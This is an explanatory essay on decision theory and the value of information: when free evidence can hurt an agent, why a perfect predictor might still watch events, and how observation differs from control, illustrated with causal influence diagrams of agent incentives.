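She therefore chooses A. Suppose she could first find out whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, B is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so she switches to B. If it isn't, A and B both pay $1,000. Finding out has the same effect as choosing B in the first place, so she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

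An agent like this could also avoid a free flood gauge. Suppose the chance of a flood is 3 per cent, evacuating costs 50 units and a flood costs 1,000 if people stay. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², staying is worth about −59.1, so the forecaster evacuates. A crude gauge reads "high" half the time and "low" the other half. The chance of a flood is 3.5 per cent after a "high" reading and 2.5 per cent after a "low" one. After a "low" reading, staying is worth about −49.4, so she would slightly prefer to stay. But before she reads the gauge, planning to evacuate on "high" and stay on "low" is worth −1,000 + 0.9875² × 950 + 0.4875² × 50, or about −61.7. She would rather evacuate without reading it, which is worth −50.

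Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead. A "low" reading might persuade the forecaster to keep people in town on the day of a flood. The possible benefits of free evidence always make up for this risk if an agent maximises expected utility, but they may not if the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

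This could be a reason to look less or a reason to reject Buchak's theory. Buchak suggested, as a compromise, that avoiding evidence might serve the agent's goals but still be a bad way to pursue the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails, because an agent with the attitude to risk that Buchak describes may also avoid evidence when all she wants is an accurate credence. The dispute has practical consequences, since some philosophers have used Buchak's theory to argue that privileged people can rationally avoid learning about their privilege. Hui argues against them in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*.

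All these results assume that the agent will do whatever seems best to her once she has the information. An agent who could decide on lottery A and stick to it, whatever she learnt about her ticket, would lose nothing by finding out. Philosophers call sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the principle that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so for free.

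Suppose you are going to bet on heads or tails, and you can first find out for free whether it will rain tomorrow. You could bet on heads if it will rain and tails if it won't, do the reverse, bet on heads either way, or bet on tails either way. The last two policies are your original options, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the best of the original two. This argument needs only a consistent ranking of the options, so it also covers agents with Allais's preferences.

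A computer could place the bet without your learning the answer, and an automatic siren could evacuate the river town while the forecaster slept. In the clock case, a machine that read the hand exactly could buy the right bet and win 40 cents every time. A human glance also makes your bet depend on the hand's position, but in the worst possible way.

Looking first is a good way to follow the rule if two further conditions hold. The observation has to completely answer some question, which the glance at the clock doesn't do. Once she has the answer, the agent also has to choose as she would have planned to beforehand, which the holder of lottery A doesn't do.

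### Looking into the opaque box

In Newcomb's problem, looking inside the opaque box may itself be a bad sign. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version in which the experimenters will show the agent its contents unless she pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether she will pay and which boxes she will then take.

An evidential decider who hasn't looked inside the opaque box takes only that box, but once she has looked, she takes both, because the transparent one adds $1,000 whatever she saw. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and she knows how she will behave. Not looking then has an expected utility of 990,000, compared with 11,000 for looking, the same figures as for taking one box and taking both in the original problem. She should therefore pay the dollar to avoid looking, and by her own standards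 she would be right to pay up to $979,000.

A causal decision theorist replies that this money is wasted, because looking can't empty the opaque box any more than taking both boxes can. A causal decider takes both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is worth nothing to her, and she wouldn't pay to look or to avoid looking. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational".

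Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis's complaint but don't think this case proves it. The evidential decider pays because she expects her later self to take both boxes, which she now regards as a mistake. She would prefer to commit to taking one box and then look for free, but she can't, so the dollar buys her a different choice later on.

They offer another case in which it doesn't. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. A light in his cell flashes twice. Each flash has a 90 per cent chance of being green if the coin landed heads, and of being red if it landed tails. He forgets the first flash before the second. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice. If he doesn't pay, seeing red gives him a credence of 0.9 that he will be tortured.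 If he does pay, the flashes must be either red then red or green then red. If both are red, the chance of torture is 0.9, because he rigged the second flash and it adds no evidence. If the first is green and the second red, the chance is 0.5, because both flashes are genuine and they cancel out. He can't tell which sequence he is in, so his credence that he will be tortured is between 0.5 and 0.9.

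Evidential decision theory tells John to pay, even though paying has no effect on the coin and he has no later choice to protect. This looks much more like avoiding bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how people should update their beliefs when they may have lost memories.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Causal decision theory has its own exceptions to Good's theorem. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines an agent who will take either a black box or a white box, and who can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The black box contains $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would look, and the white box contains $2 if it predicted that she would not. The other box is empty in each case. At the start, she thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

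If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected her to, so she takes the black box, which from her present point of view has an expected payoff of only 50 cents. Her choice changes because she learns that she has looked, regardless of what she learns about the rain.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you tend to take when you have no evidence about either, and has put $1 in that one. A friend who saw this gives you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If you read the note, you will follow it and expect to get 90 cents, whereas if you ignore it, you will take your usual box and can expect to get the full dollar.

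Schwarz traces these failures to Good's formula for the value of looking. The formula averages the expected utility of the best act after each result, weighted by the agent's present credences. In the Newcomb case, an evidential decider who is sure that she won't look and will take one box is nearly sure that the million is there. The value of looking under Good's formula is therefore close to $1,001,000, but if she did look, she would almost certainly see an empty box.

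Schwarz reconstructs the proof and finds that it needs several conditions:

- Each result must be as likely if the agent looks as if she acts at once. The Newcomb case breaks this for evidential decision theory, and the rain case breaks it for causal decision theory.
- An act must be as likely to lead to a given amount of utility after she has found out a result as it would be if the result held and she hadn't found out. A crime novel breaks this if a plot summary spoils it.
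- Choosing at once must be worth as much as the best single act. The psychologist's boxes break this for causal decision theory: without the note, each box seems to have an even chance of holding the dollar, but you expect to pick the right one.
- The possible results must exclude one another.

Ahmed and Salow need a blurred glance to violate the last condition, but Schwarz goes further and concludes that in realistic cases the possible answers to a question never fully describe what someone would learn by finding out the answer. When a reader finds out who a book's villain is, for example, she also learns that she now knows, and this spoils the book.

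The psychologist's boxes seem to be a problem for Ahmed and Salow's rule too. Suppose a machine could follow the note for you. You would value using the machine at 90 cents and either box by itself at 50 cents, so you would use the machine. But you would have expected a dollar if nobody had offered you the machine. An added option can make someone worse off if another person has based the payoffs on what she would have done without it.

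### Forecasts that end insurance

Information can also harm an agent by changing what other people are willing to do. Suppose a hailstorm will destroy the crop on one of two farms, and neither farmer knows which. The other farm will produce 100 units. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of units he ends up with, so each additional unit matters less to him than the one before.

If each farmer keeps his own crop, his expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. If they agree to share, each gets 50 units for certain, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Suppose an accurate forecaster announces which farm the storm will hit before they agree. The farmer whose crop is safe no longer has a selfish reason to share it, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is only 5. Each would give up as much as 25 of his 50 units to delay the announcement until they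 had agreed to share.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) argued that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. The news does not harm them if it comes after they have traded.

A person can still profit from foresight if no one else has it. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone owns the same claims to next year's corn, and the harvest may be good or bad. Someone who privately learns how the harvest will turn out can trade at the old prices and raise his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices change at once and expected utility stays at 9.54. People may therefore spend a lot on forecasts that only move wealth from one person to another.

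This assumes that nobody can use the forecast to produce more. If a warning let the threatened farmer save some of his crop, the forecast might be worth losing the insurance, but with these utilities he would have to save more than about 17 units. *The Two Faces of Information* similarly finds that public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the market's ability to insure them. The farmers would do best to sign the insurance contract first and then listen to the forecast.

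A private forecast can also spoil the agreement if the other farmer knows that it exists. A farmer who can foresee the storm will want to share only if it is going to hit her own farm. Her neighbour can work this out, so he will refuse any offer she makes. If she could show him that she did not know where the storm was going, they could insure each other.

### Chicken against a driver who foresees your move

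In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants a crash. In the table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst, and the foreseer's payoff comes first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseer swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Foreseer goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

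Suppose one driver can foresee what the other will do, and the other knows this. If she foresees that he will go straight, her best reply is to swerve, which gets her 2 instead of 1. If she foresees that he will swerve, her best reply is to go straight. He therefore gets 4 by going straight and 2 by swerving, so he goes straight and she swerves.

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. It requires one player to know in advance what the other will choose, and the other player to be aware of this.

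If we treat the payoffs as utilities, two ordinary drivers who each swerve half the time expect 2.5 each. If one of them secretly gained foresight and the other drove as before, she would get 4 half the time and 2 the rest, for an average of 3. If the other driver found out about her foresight, she would get 2. Good's theorem holds for the secret foreseer because her looking doesn't affect how anyone else behaves.

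There are 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. Brams finds that in six of them, including Chicken, an ordinary player can get his best outcome in this way while the omniscient player gets a lower-ranked one. In two more games, the ordinary player does better than the omniscient one, but another outcome would have been better for both.

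Brams escapes the paradox by changing the rules so that players can make further moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, denies that this resolves the paradox for normal-form games, where each player simply picks a strategy. He also describes a case in which omniscience helps. Players who each try to get the best outcome for the other can leave everyone worse off, like two people who keep holding a door for each other, but an omniscient player would avoid this.

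### Committing to ignore the forecast

The foreseer in Chicken loses because the other driver can rely on her to act on what she foresees. She could therefore try to bind herself to ignore it. If she locks her steering wheel so that the car can only go straight, and the other driver sees this in time, his best reply is to swerve, and she gets 4. Giving up her foresight would only return her to the ordinary game, where she could expect 2.5.

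Locking the wheel is dangerous because the other driver might not notice, might not believe it, or might have locked his own wheel first. If *d* is the probability that her commitment deters him, her expected utility is 4*d* + 1 × (1 − *d*), which is more than 2 if *d* is above one-third. But a real crash is usually much worse than the one in the table. If its utility were −100 instead of 1, *d* would have to be above about 0.98.

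If her wheel is locked, she has nothing left to decide. Suppose instead that she has only announced, sincerely, that she will go straight whatever she foresees, and she then foresees that the other driver will go straight anyway. She can still swerve, so does her commitment give her any reason not to?

Defenders of resolute choice think that if going straight was part of the best plan available to the driver, she should carry it out even when it turns out badly. Cohesive decision theory, which Isaacs and Levinstein attribute to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, can support a similar answer. Roughly, the theory is that you should follow the plan you would have committed yourself to at the start of your life, before anyone had predicted your choices. A driver who always abandons her commitment when it fails will also have trouble deterring anyone who knows her well.

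Those who disagree say that the commitment was only a means of making the other driver swerve. Since he won't swerve, keeping it would only cause a crash. Some philosophers, whose view Ahmed and Salow mention in discussing Allais's lotteries, hold that practical rationality applies to a person at each moment, not to her whole life. On that view, what she would have wanted earlier doesn't bind her now. A causal decision theorist can treat her commitment like a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which is worth having beforehand but gives her no reason to act on it when the time comes.

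The case for swerving seems stronger if the drivers will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened. If a driver expects to play again tomorrow, keeping her word by not swerving today may make her next commitment more convincing, and even her critics can count that as a reason not to swerve. But she would have to survive the crash to benefit, and the benefit would have to outweigh the harm.

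## Watching for its own sake

A football fan may watch every minute of a match on television without being able to affect it or making any decision that depends on the result. Some fans watch the recording the next day, when they already know the score. The value of information is zero in both cases because it measures only how much information improves decisions. If a predictor has a reason to watch an event that affects none of its decisions, it might be that it wants accurate beliefs for their own sake, enjoys watching, wants to know what the event is like, or feels that it owes the people involved its attention.

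### Accuracy as an end

Some philosophers think that accurate beliefs are valuable for their own sake. To measure how much accuracy a predictor could gain by looking, we need a way to score beliefs. A common choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. An agent with a credence of *p* in an event gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't.

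Before looking, the agent expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If it sees the outcome, its credence moves to 1 or 0 and its penalty falls to zero, so its expected gain from looking is *p*(1 − *p*). This gain is 0.25 for a fair coin toss, 0.0099 at a credence of 0.99, and zero at certainty.

A predictor that cared only about accuracy would therefore gain about 25 times as much from watching a coin land as from watching an event it had forecast with a credence of 0.99. This may suggest that accuracy is the wrong goal, since hardly anyone cares how a random coin lands. A defender of accuracy can reply that some truths matter more than others, so a truth about one's child should have more weight in the score than a truth about a coin. But a predictor that is already certain would still gain nothing from watching, whatever the weight.

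Looking can even reduce expected accuracy if an agent doubts its own reasoning. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops Good's assumption that the agent is sure it will update by conditionalization, and argues that rationality can then require refusing free and relevant information. Suppose a predictor with a credence of 0.99 thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that looking will confuse it and make it certain of the wrong outcome, for a penalty of 1. Its expected penalty is 0.02 if it looks and 0.0099 if it doesn't.

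### Suspense and surprise

Watching can also be exciting. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) defines a moment as suspenseful if the viewer's beliefs may be about to change a lot, and surprising if they have just changed a lot.

In their model an event unfolds in stages, and the viewer updates by Bayes's theorem at each one. Take the change in the viewer's credence in each possible outcome from one stage to the next, square it, and add up the squares. Call the total *M*, for movement. Then:

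- Suspense is *u*(the expected value of *M* for the next stage).
- Surprise is *u*(the value of *M* since the last stage).

The function *u* rises more and more slowly as the movement grows, and *u*(0) = 0. In the baseline version, *u* is the square root.

Ely and colleagues illustrate this with the men's semi-finals of the 2011 US Open. Federer had several match points against Djoković and still lost, so the estimated chances swung sharply. Nadal dominated Murray from the start, and the chances moved much less. If a viewer had known both winners beforehand, their credences would not have changed during either match. A perfect predictor's credences never change during any event, so it feels neither suspense nor surprise.

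For a predictor that is only nearly perfect, the two feelings fade at different rates. The table covers an event with two possible outcomes, which the viewer sees settled in a single step:

| Error rate | Expected gain in accuracy | Suspense | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a fair coin) | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0014 | 0.000003 |
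| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected movement here is twice the expected gain in accuracy, and suspense is the square root of that movement, so suspense shrinks more slowly than the accuracy gain as the predictor improves. At an error rate of 0.01, a predictor gains 4 per cent as much accuracy as someone watching a coin toss but feels 20 per cent as much suspense. One time in a hundred, when its prediction is wrong, it is almost twice as surprised as someone watching a coin toss.

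Suspense also adds up if an event unfolds gradually. Spreading the same expected movement evenly over 100 stages multiplies the total suspense by ten. A long match could therefore give the predictor with a 1 per cent error rate about twice as much suspense as a single coin toss, though a perfect predictor would still get none.

Some evidence suggests that the definitions capture what viewers feel. In *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), participants' responses during a task based on blackjack supported the definition of suspense. In *Unscripted Drama* (2020), Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues studied minute-by-minute television audiences for English Premier League football, with close to 50,000 observations, and found that suspense and surprise partly explain how many people watch. Audiences also responded to what they call shock, the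 difference between the chances before the match and the current chances, which a perfect predictor would not feel either.

These results concern viewers who don't know how the event ends. A predictor could still be in suspense about something it hadn't forecast, such as the score in a match whose winner it had foreseen. Ely and colleagues also note that viewers have to care about the outcome, but not so much that they are in no mood for entertainment, as when awaiting the result of surgery.

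### Stories with the endings given away

If enjoyment came mainly from uncertainty, giving away the ending of a story should spoil it. Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011), in *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, tested this with 819 people from a university's psychology subject pool and 12 short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie and Anton Chekhov. Each person read three stories. One came unaltered, another came after a separate paragraph that revealed the outcome, and a third had that paragraph built in as its opening. The readers then rated each story from 1 to 10:

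| Kind of story | Average rating, unspoiled | Average rating, spoiled | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.18 |
| Mystery | 6.60 | 7.29 | 0.34 |
| Literary | 5.03 | 5.50 | 0.22 |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the ratings, and all three values are small. Building the spoiler into the story made no difference. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers who learn an outcome in a story's first paragraph expect a further revelation at the end.

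They offer two explanations for why spoilers might help. Readers who know the ending may find the story easier to follow, or they may feel more tension, like an audience that knows Oedipus's fate when he doesn't. The second explanation fits poorly with a definition of suspense based on changing beliefs, since the audience's beliefs about his fate don't change. Perhaps people can fear for a character while imagining his situation, even though they know what will happen to him.

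Other researchers have not found the same benefit. Levine, Betzner and Autry (2016), in *The Effect of Spoilers on the Enjoyment of Short Stories*, closely followed the earlier method but used different stories. Spoilers before a story reduced enjoyment, and spoilers in the middle had no discernible effect. Johnson and Rosenbaum had 412 students each read one spoiled and one unspoiled story. The students enjoyed the unspoiled stories more, with an effect size of 0.23. For film and television, the two researchers found only small, qualified effects, according to the University of Maine's *Spoilers aren’t all rotten, they can enhance thrills for some moviegoers*.

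Levine and Raines (2025), in *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, gave 326 college students three stories with surprise endings. One story had no spoiler, one followed a plausible interpretation of its theme, and one followed a summary of its main plot points and ending. Neither kind of spoiler significantly affected enjoyment, nor did a delay between the spoiler and the story.

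In *Spoilers as Self-Protection*, Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe (2024) let 189 students choose whether to read a review that gave away the ending of a suspenseful television episode or one that didn't, before they watched the climax. Those who were more worried about the characters, and so about their own distress, were more likely to choose the spoiler. Reading it made no difference to their enjoyment or suspense at the end, but this is weaker evidence about what spoilers do, because the students who chose them already differed from the rest.

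Whether spoilers help or harm enjoyment on average is unclear, but the effect is small either way. Leavitt and Christenfeld's readers gave spoiled stories average ratings of 5.5 to 7.3, so people can enjoy a story whose ending they know. But a predictor may know much more than the ending. If it has foreseen every sentence, it is more like someone rereading a favourite novel for the tenth time. Many people enjoy this, although some get bored.

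A predictor's enjoyment of watching doesn't show that watching has final value, because its reason to watch may be instrumental: watching gives it a pleasure it could have got in some other way. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel, although some may just be wary of leaving the lives they have.

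A very good predictor might be able to do in its imagination what this machine does. If it could imagine tomorrow's concert so vividly that it enjoyed imagining it as much as being there, it would not need to go for the pleasure of it.

### What it is like to see it

The predictor might still not know what the concert is like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a similar gap. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learnt every physical fact about colour vision. He asked whether she learns anything when she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time.

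Jackson said that Mary learns something when she first sees red, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later changed his mind. David Lewis thought that Mary gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red. Earl Conee thought that she becomes acquainted with what seeing red is like, which he distinguished from learning a fact about it. Daniel Dennett denied that someone who really knew every physical fact would gain anything by looking. The predictor doesn't have to decide between Jackson, Lewis and Conee, because on all three views Mary gains something by looking.

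This gives a predictor a reason to see its first red thing, but not every red thing. After a hundred tomatoes, Mary knows what it will be like to see another. Likewise, a predictor that has watched many floods knows what watching the next one will be like, unless that flood is very unusual. Acquaintance with the particular event would have to be valuable to give the predictor a reason to watch a familiar kind of event.

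People sometimes seem to value seeing something for its own sake. Visitors to Paris queue for the *Mona Lisa* because they want to see the panel that Leonardo painted, although a good copy would look much the same to most of them. Some would probably go even if they could never mention it to anyone, so wanting to tell their friends about it probably doesn't explain every visit.

Knowing everything can also rule out some experiences. David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised this problem in the 1990s against the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want if fully informed. Full information is supposed to include first-hand knowledge of what each possible life would be like. But some experiences depend on ignorance, and an agent that already knows everything can't learn first-hand what surprise is like.

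A defender of the theory can reply that the agent might remember being surprised before it was fully informed. It could even live through each life with temporary amnesia and then recover its memories. But a remembered surprise might not seem the same to someone who now knows everything.

A perfect predictor that has always known everything has no memory of being surprised. Watching more events wouldn't change that, because it would already know how they ended. If it wanted to be surprised, it would have to stop making some of its forecasts, much as film fans avoid trailers.

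### Being there

A father can predict almost everything about his daughter's graduation. She will walk across a stage, shake somebody's hand and sit down again. He still has a reason to go, because parents attend to see their child graduate, not to find out what will happen.

Part of his reason to go is instrumental, since his daughter would be hurt if he didn't. But he may also go because he loves her, and going is part of loving her. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued more generally that valuing people or things partly means acting in ways that express the right attitudes towards them, and that this can't be reduced to producing good results.

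The two reasons are easier to separate when nobody else would notice you watching. Suppose your friend is dying and will not wake up, and her doctors have explained exactly what will happen. You can't comfort her or learn anything by staying, but many people would think you still have a reason to sit with her.

A sceptic can explain this as the effect of a good habit. Staying with friends usually does them a lot of good, and people who are in the habit of staying do so even when it can't help. They might also feel guilty later if they left. A defender of witnessing will answer that they would feel guilty because they think they had a reason to stay.

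If the defender is right, this reason doesn't get weaker as forecasts get better. The father has as much reason to attend if his forecasts are wrong one time in a million as if they are wrong one time in ten. Foreseeing the ceremony in detail the week before wouldn't replace attending, because he would have paid attention to a forecast and missed his daughter crossing the stage.

This reason applies to far fewer events than curiosity does. A father's reason to attend his daughter's graduation depends on his relationship with her, so he has little or no such reason to attend a stranger's. It can also count against watching, since a predictor that has foreseen a couple's argument would usually show them more respect by leaving them alone.

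### Paying to know and paying not to know

Decision theory can represent all these reasons if utilities depend partly on what the agent knows. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discuss this possibility in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). In Good's proof, the utility of an outcome depends only on the act and the state of the world. If knowledge matters too, "healthy and knows it" and "healthy but doesn't know it" are different outcomes and can have different utilities. An agent that maximises expected utility can then pay to learn something useless, or to avoid learning it.

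Suppose Ann has an even chance of having inherited an incurable disease, and knowing whether she has it would not change any of her decisions. Compared with not knowing, finding out that she is healthy would be worth 10 units to her, and finding out that she is ill would be worth −30. A test has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so she would rather not take it. Ben is in the same position but finds uncertainty harder to live with. For him the two results are worth 25 and −15, so the test has an expected value of 5 and he would take it. People at risk of Huntington's disease differ in the same way. Most decline the genetic test, but some want to know.

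For a predictor, we can write *w* for the value of watching an event apart from any decision it might improve:

value of watching = value of information + *w* − cost of watching

If the predictor is certain, the value of information is zero, so it should watch only if *w* is greater than the cost. The father should go to the graduation if being there is worth more to him than the journey costs. The equation doesn't explain why he values being there, and *w* would be the same if he went only for pleasure. The equation is also easy to abuse, since someone could explain almost any observation by choosing a large enough *w* afterwards.

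Experiments show that people often pay for information they can't use. Participants will give up money to learn a lottery's result early, even though knowing it changes neither the odds nor the prize. Pigeons make similar choices after learning the odds by trial and error.

*Paying For Confidence* (2010) reports experiments in which people about to make a risky decision were willing to pay to find out how likely it was to be the right one, even if the answer wouldn't change what they did. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the chance that a prize is in box A rather than box B is 0.9 or 0.6. You should open box A in either case, but you might still want to know how the coin landed first.

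The study attributes this to a "confidence effect". People want to rule out the bad news that the chance is only 0.6. They can't expect to be more confident on average, because 0.9 and 0.6 average to the 0.75 they started with, so they seem to be paying for the hope of feeling surer about their choice. Further versions of the experiment suggested that an intrinsic preference for information was probably not the cause.

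A perfect predictor already knows whether the news is bad, so it would have no reason to seek this kind of confidence. The lottery experiments also don't show whether anyone values watching for its own sake, since the participants didn't know the result when they paid. A better test would be to tell people the result first and then ask whether they would pay to watch the draw. Football fans who buy recordings of famous victories already know the result, although they may be paying only for the pleasure of seeing their team win again.

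## Forecasting an event and knowing how to change it

A predictor that foresees an event may still be able to change it before it happens. The value of control is the expected gain from being able to set a variable, and it can be high even when an agent has nothing left to learn about the event. But to achieve that gain, the agent has to know what its actions would cause, and it can forecast perfectly without knowing that.

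### A gate across the river

Suppose the flood forecaster is certain that the river will flood the town if nobody interferes. Looking at the river is worth nothing to her, because she will evacuate the town whatever she sees. Now suppose she can close a gate upstream without losing anything, and the gate is sure to stop the flood. The gate is worth 50 units, because she would otherwise lose that much by evacuating. If the only road out of town is closed, so that nobody can leave, the gate is worth 1,000 units, because she would otherwise lose that much in the flood.

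More generally, let *p* be the probability of a flood if nobody interferes and, as before, let *c* be the cost of evacuating and *L* the loss from a flood if people stay. If people can leave, a free, reliable gate is worth min(*pL*, *c*), the forecaster's expected loss with neither a gate nor a look ahead. A perfect look is worth *pc* less, because a forecaster who can only look still has to evacuate whenever a flood is coming.

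| Probability of a flood | Perfect look, if people can leave | Gate, if people can leave | Gate, if nobody can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 47.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

If nobody can leave and there is no gate, looking has no value, however likely a flood is, because the forecaster has no decision to make. The gate also has no value if she is certain that no flood is coming. The value of looking and the value of the gate differ most when she is certain that a flood is coming.

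*The Value of Information and Control*, an online textbook chapter at artint.info, compares the two for someone deciding whether to report a fire when tampering may have set off the alarm. Before each of her decisions, knowing whether there was tampering is worth 1.7 units to her, while controlling the tampering is worth 1.9. Control can also destroy information. If she had to decide whether there would be smoke without knowing whether there was a fire, she would be 0.6 units worse off than if she had left the smoke alone, because smoke would no longer be a sign of fire.

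### Two switches that always agree

The philosopher Cartwright (1979) describes a letter from TIAA, which insures college teachers. People with TIAA life insurance live longer on average than customers of insurers that serve the general public. This could help forecast how long a customer will live, but buying a policy is not an effective way to live longer.

Someone can predict an event perfectly without knowing how to change it. Suppose a left switch and a right switch are each on half the time and are always in the same position. Anyone who sees one can predict the other perfectly. The left switch might control the right one, in which case turning the left one on will turn the right one on too. But if a hidden timer controls both, overriding the left switch will have no effect on the right one, which will still be on half the time. A forecaster who had seen the switches match a million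 times would still not know which explanation was true.

She could test whether the left switch drives the right one or a timer drives both by tossing a coin ten times and setting the left switch according to each toss. If the left switch drives the right one, they will agree every time, so a single disagreement would rule out that explanation. If a timer drives both, they will agree on any given try with probability 1/2, and on all ten with probability 1/1,024. Ten agreements therefore favour the first explanation by 1,024 to 1. If she had thought the two explanations equally likely, her credence that the left switch drives the right one would rise to about 0.999. If she had given that explanation only one chance in a thousand, it would rise to about 0.51.

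The coin matters because a good forecaster could easily spoil the experiment. If she set the left switch to match her forecast for the right one, the two switches would agree whichever explanation was true. But if she knew that both switches would be off unless someone interfered, she could test the explanations in one try by turning the left switch on and seeing whether the right one followed.

A perfect forecaster can foresee an experiment's result only if the experiment will take place, so she can't skip it and rely on foresight instead. She can therefore have a reason to intervene in order to learn, even though her forecasts are never wrong.

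Like any observation, the experiment is worth doing only if it might improve a decision. Suppose the right switch runs a pump, both switches are about to be off, and running the pump would save 100 units. Turning on the left switch costs 60. If the two explanations are equally likely, she expects turning it on to save only 50 units, so she would leave it off. If she could experiment first for free, she would have an even chance of discovering that the left switch works and would then gain 40 units by using it, so the experiment is worth about 20 units.

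The right switch might also drive the left one, or a hidden cause might act alongside either switch. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) gives an example with five candidate explanations for a correlation. If an intervention on one variable changes the other, that result eliminates three of them. The forecaster may also have to set the right switch to narrow down the rest.

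*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes three levels of causal information. The observational level concerns what happens when nobody intervenes, the interventional level concerns what would happen if somebody did, and the counterfactual level includes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each level determines the ones below it, so someone who knew what every intervention would do, including doing nothing, would know what to expect if she left things alone. Lower levels generally do not determine higher ones. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not settle the effects of interventions.

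Forecasts can still guide action. A forecaster may know enough about how the switches work to rule out a hidden timer. Even if she can't, acting on a variable can differ greatly from observing it only if the variable is tightly correlated with the hidden cause, as *Causal Channels* (Shu, 2021) shows. The switches are an extreme case, because the left switch always matches the timer.

### Drawing the decision

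An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It has chance nodes for things the agent doesn't choose, decision nodes for its choices, and utility nodes for what it cares about. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents an influence, while an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) contrasts these compact diagrams with the trees decision theorists also use, which show each sequence of events separately.

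Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a program that recommends how many calories someone should eat. Its aim is to make the user fit. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the program can't observe, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. A version of their diagram has these arrows:

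- physical activity → fitness ← recommended calories
- physical activity → step count → recommended calories
- step count → estimated walking distance → recommended calories
- tracker designer → tracker firmware → step count
- tracker firmware → recommended calories
- physical activity → dirty gym clothes

To find out whether another observation could help, we trace the paths along which information can travel. There are three rules:

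- If A influences C only through B, learning B closes the path between A and C. The user's activity tells us nothing more about the estimated distance once we know the step count.
- If B influences both A and C, learning B closes the path between them.
- If A and C both influence B, the path between them is closed until we learn B or something that B affects. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. Once we know it has gone off, hearing about an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

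The test for whether observing a variable can be valuable applies only to variables that are not effects of the agent's decision. It assumes that the agent already knows its decision and everything else it can observe. If no open path links the variable to a utility that the decision can affect, observing it is worthless whatever the probabilities and utilities are. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that the test is also complete, meaning that if there is an open path, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the observation valuable.

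The test for control starts by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the first test. Controlling a variable can be valuable only if a chain of arrows still leads from it to a utility. The chain may go straight to the utility, as it does from physical activity to fitness. It may also pass through the decision. For example, better firmware in the tracker would give the program a more accurate step count.

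In the table, "yes" means that the arrows leave room for a positive value:

| Variable | Worth observing? | Worth controlling? | Worth controlling if the program already knows the user's activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Step count | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimated walking distance | No | No | No |
| Tracker designer | No | Yes | No |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No | No |

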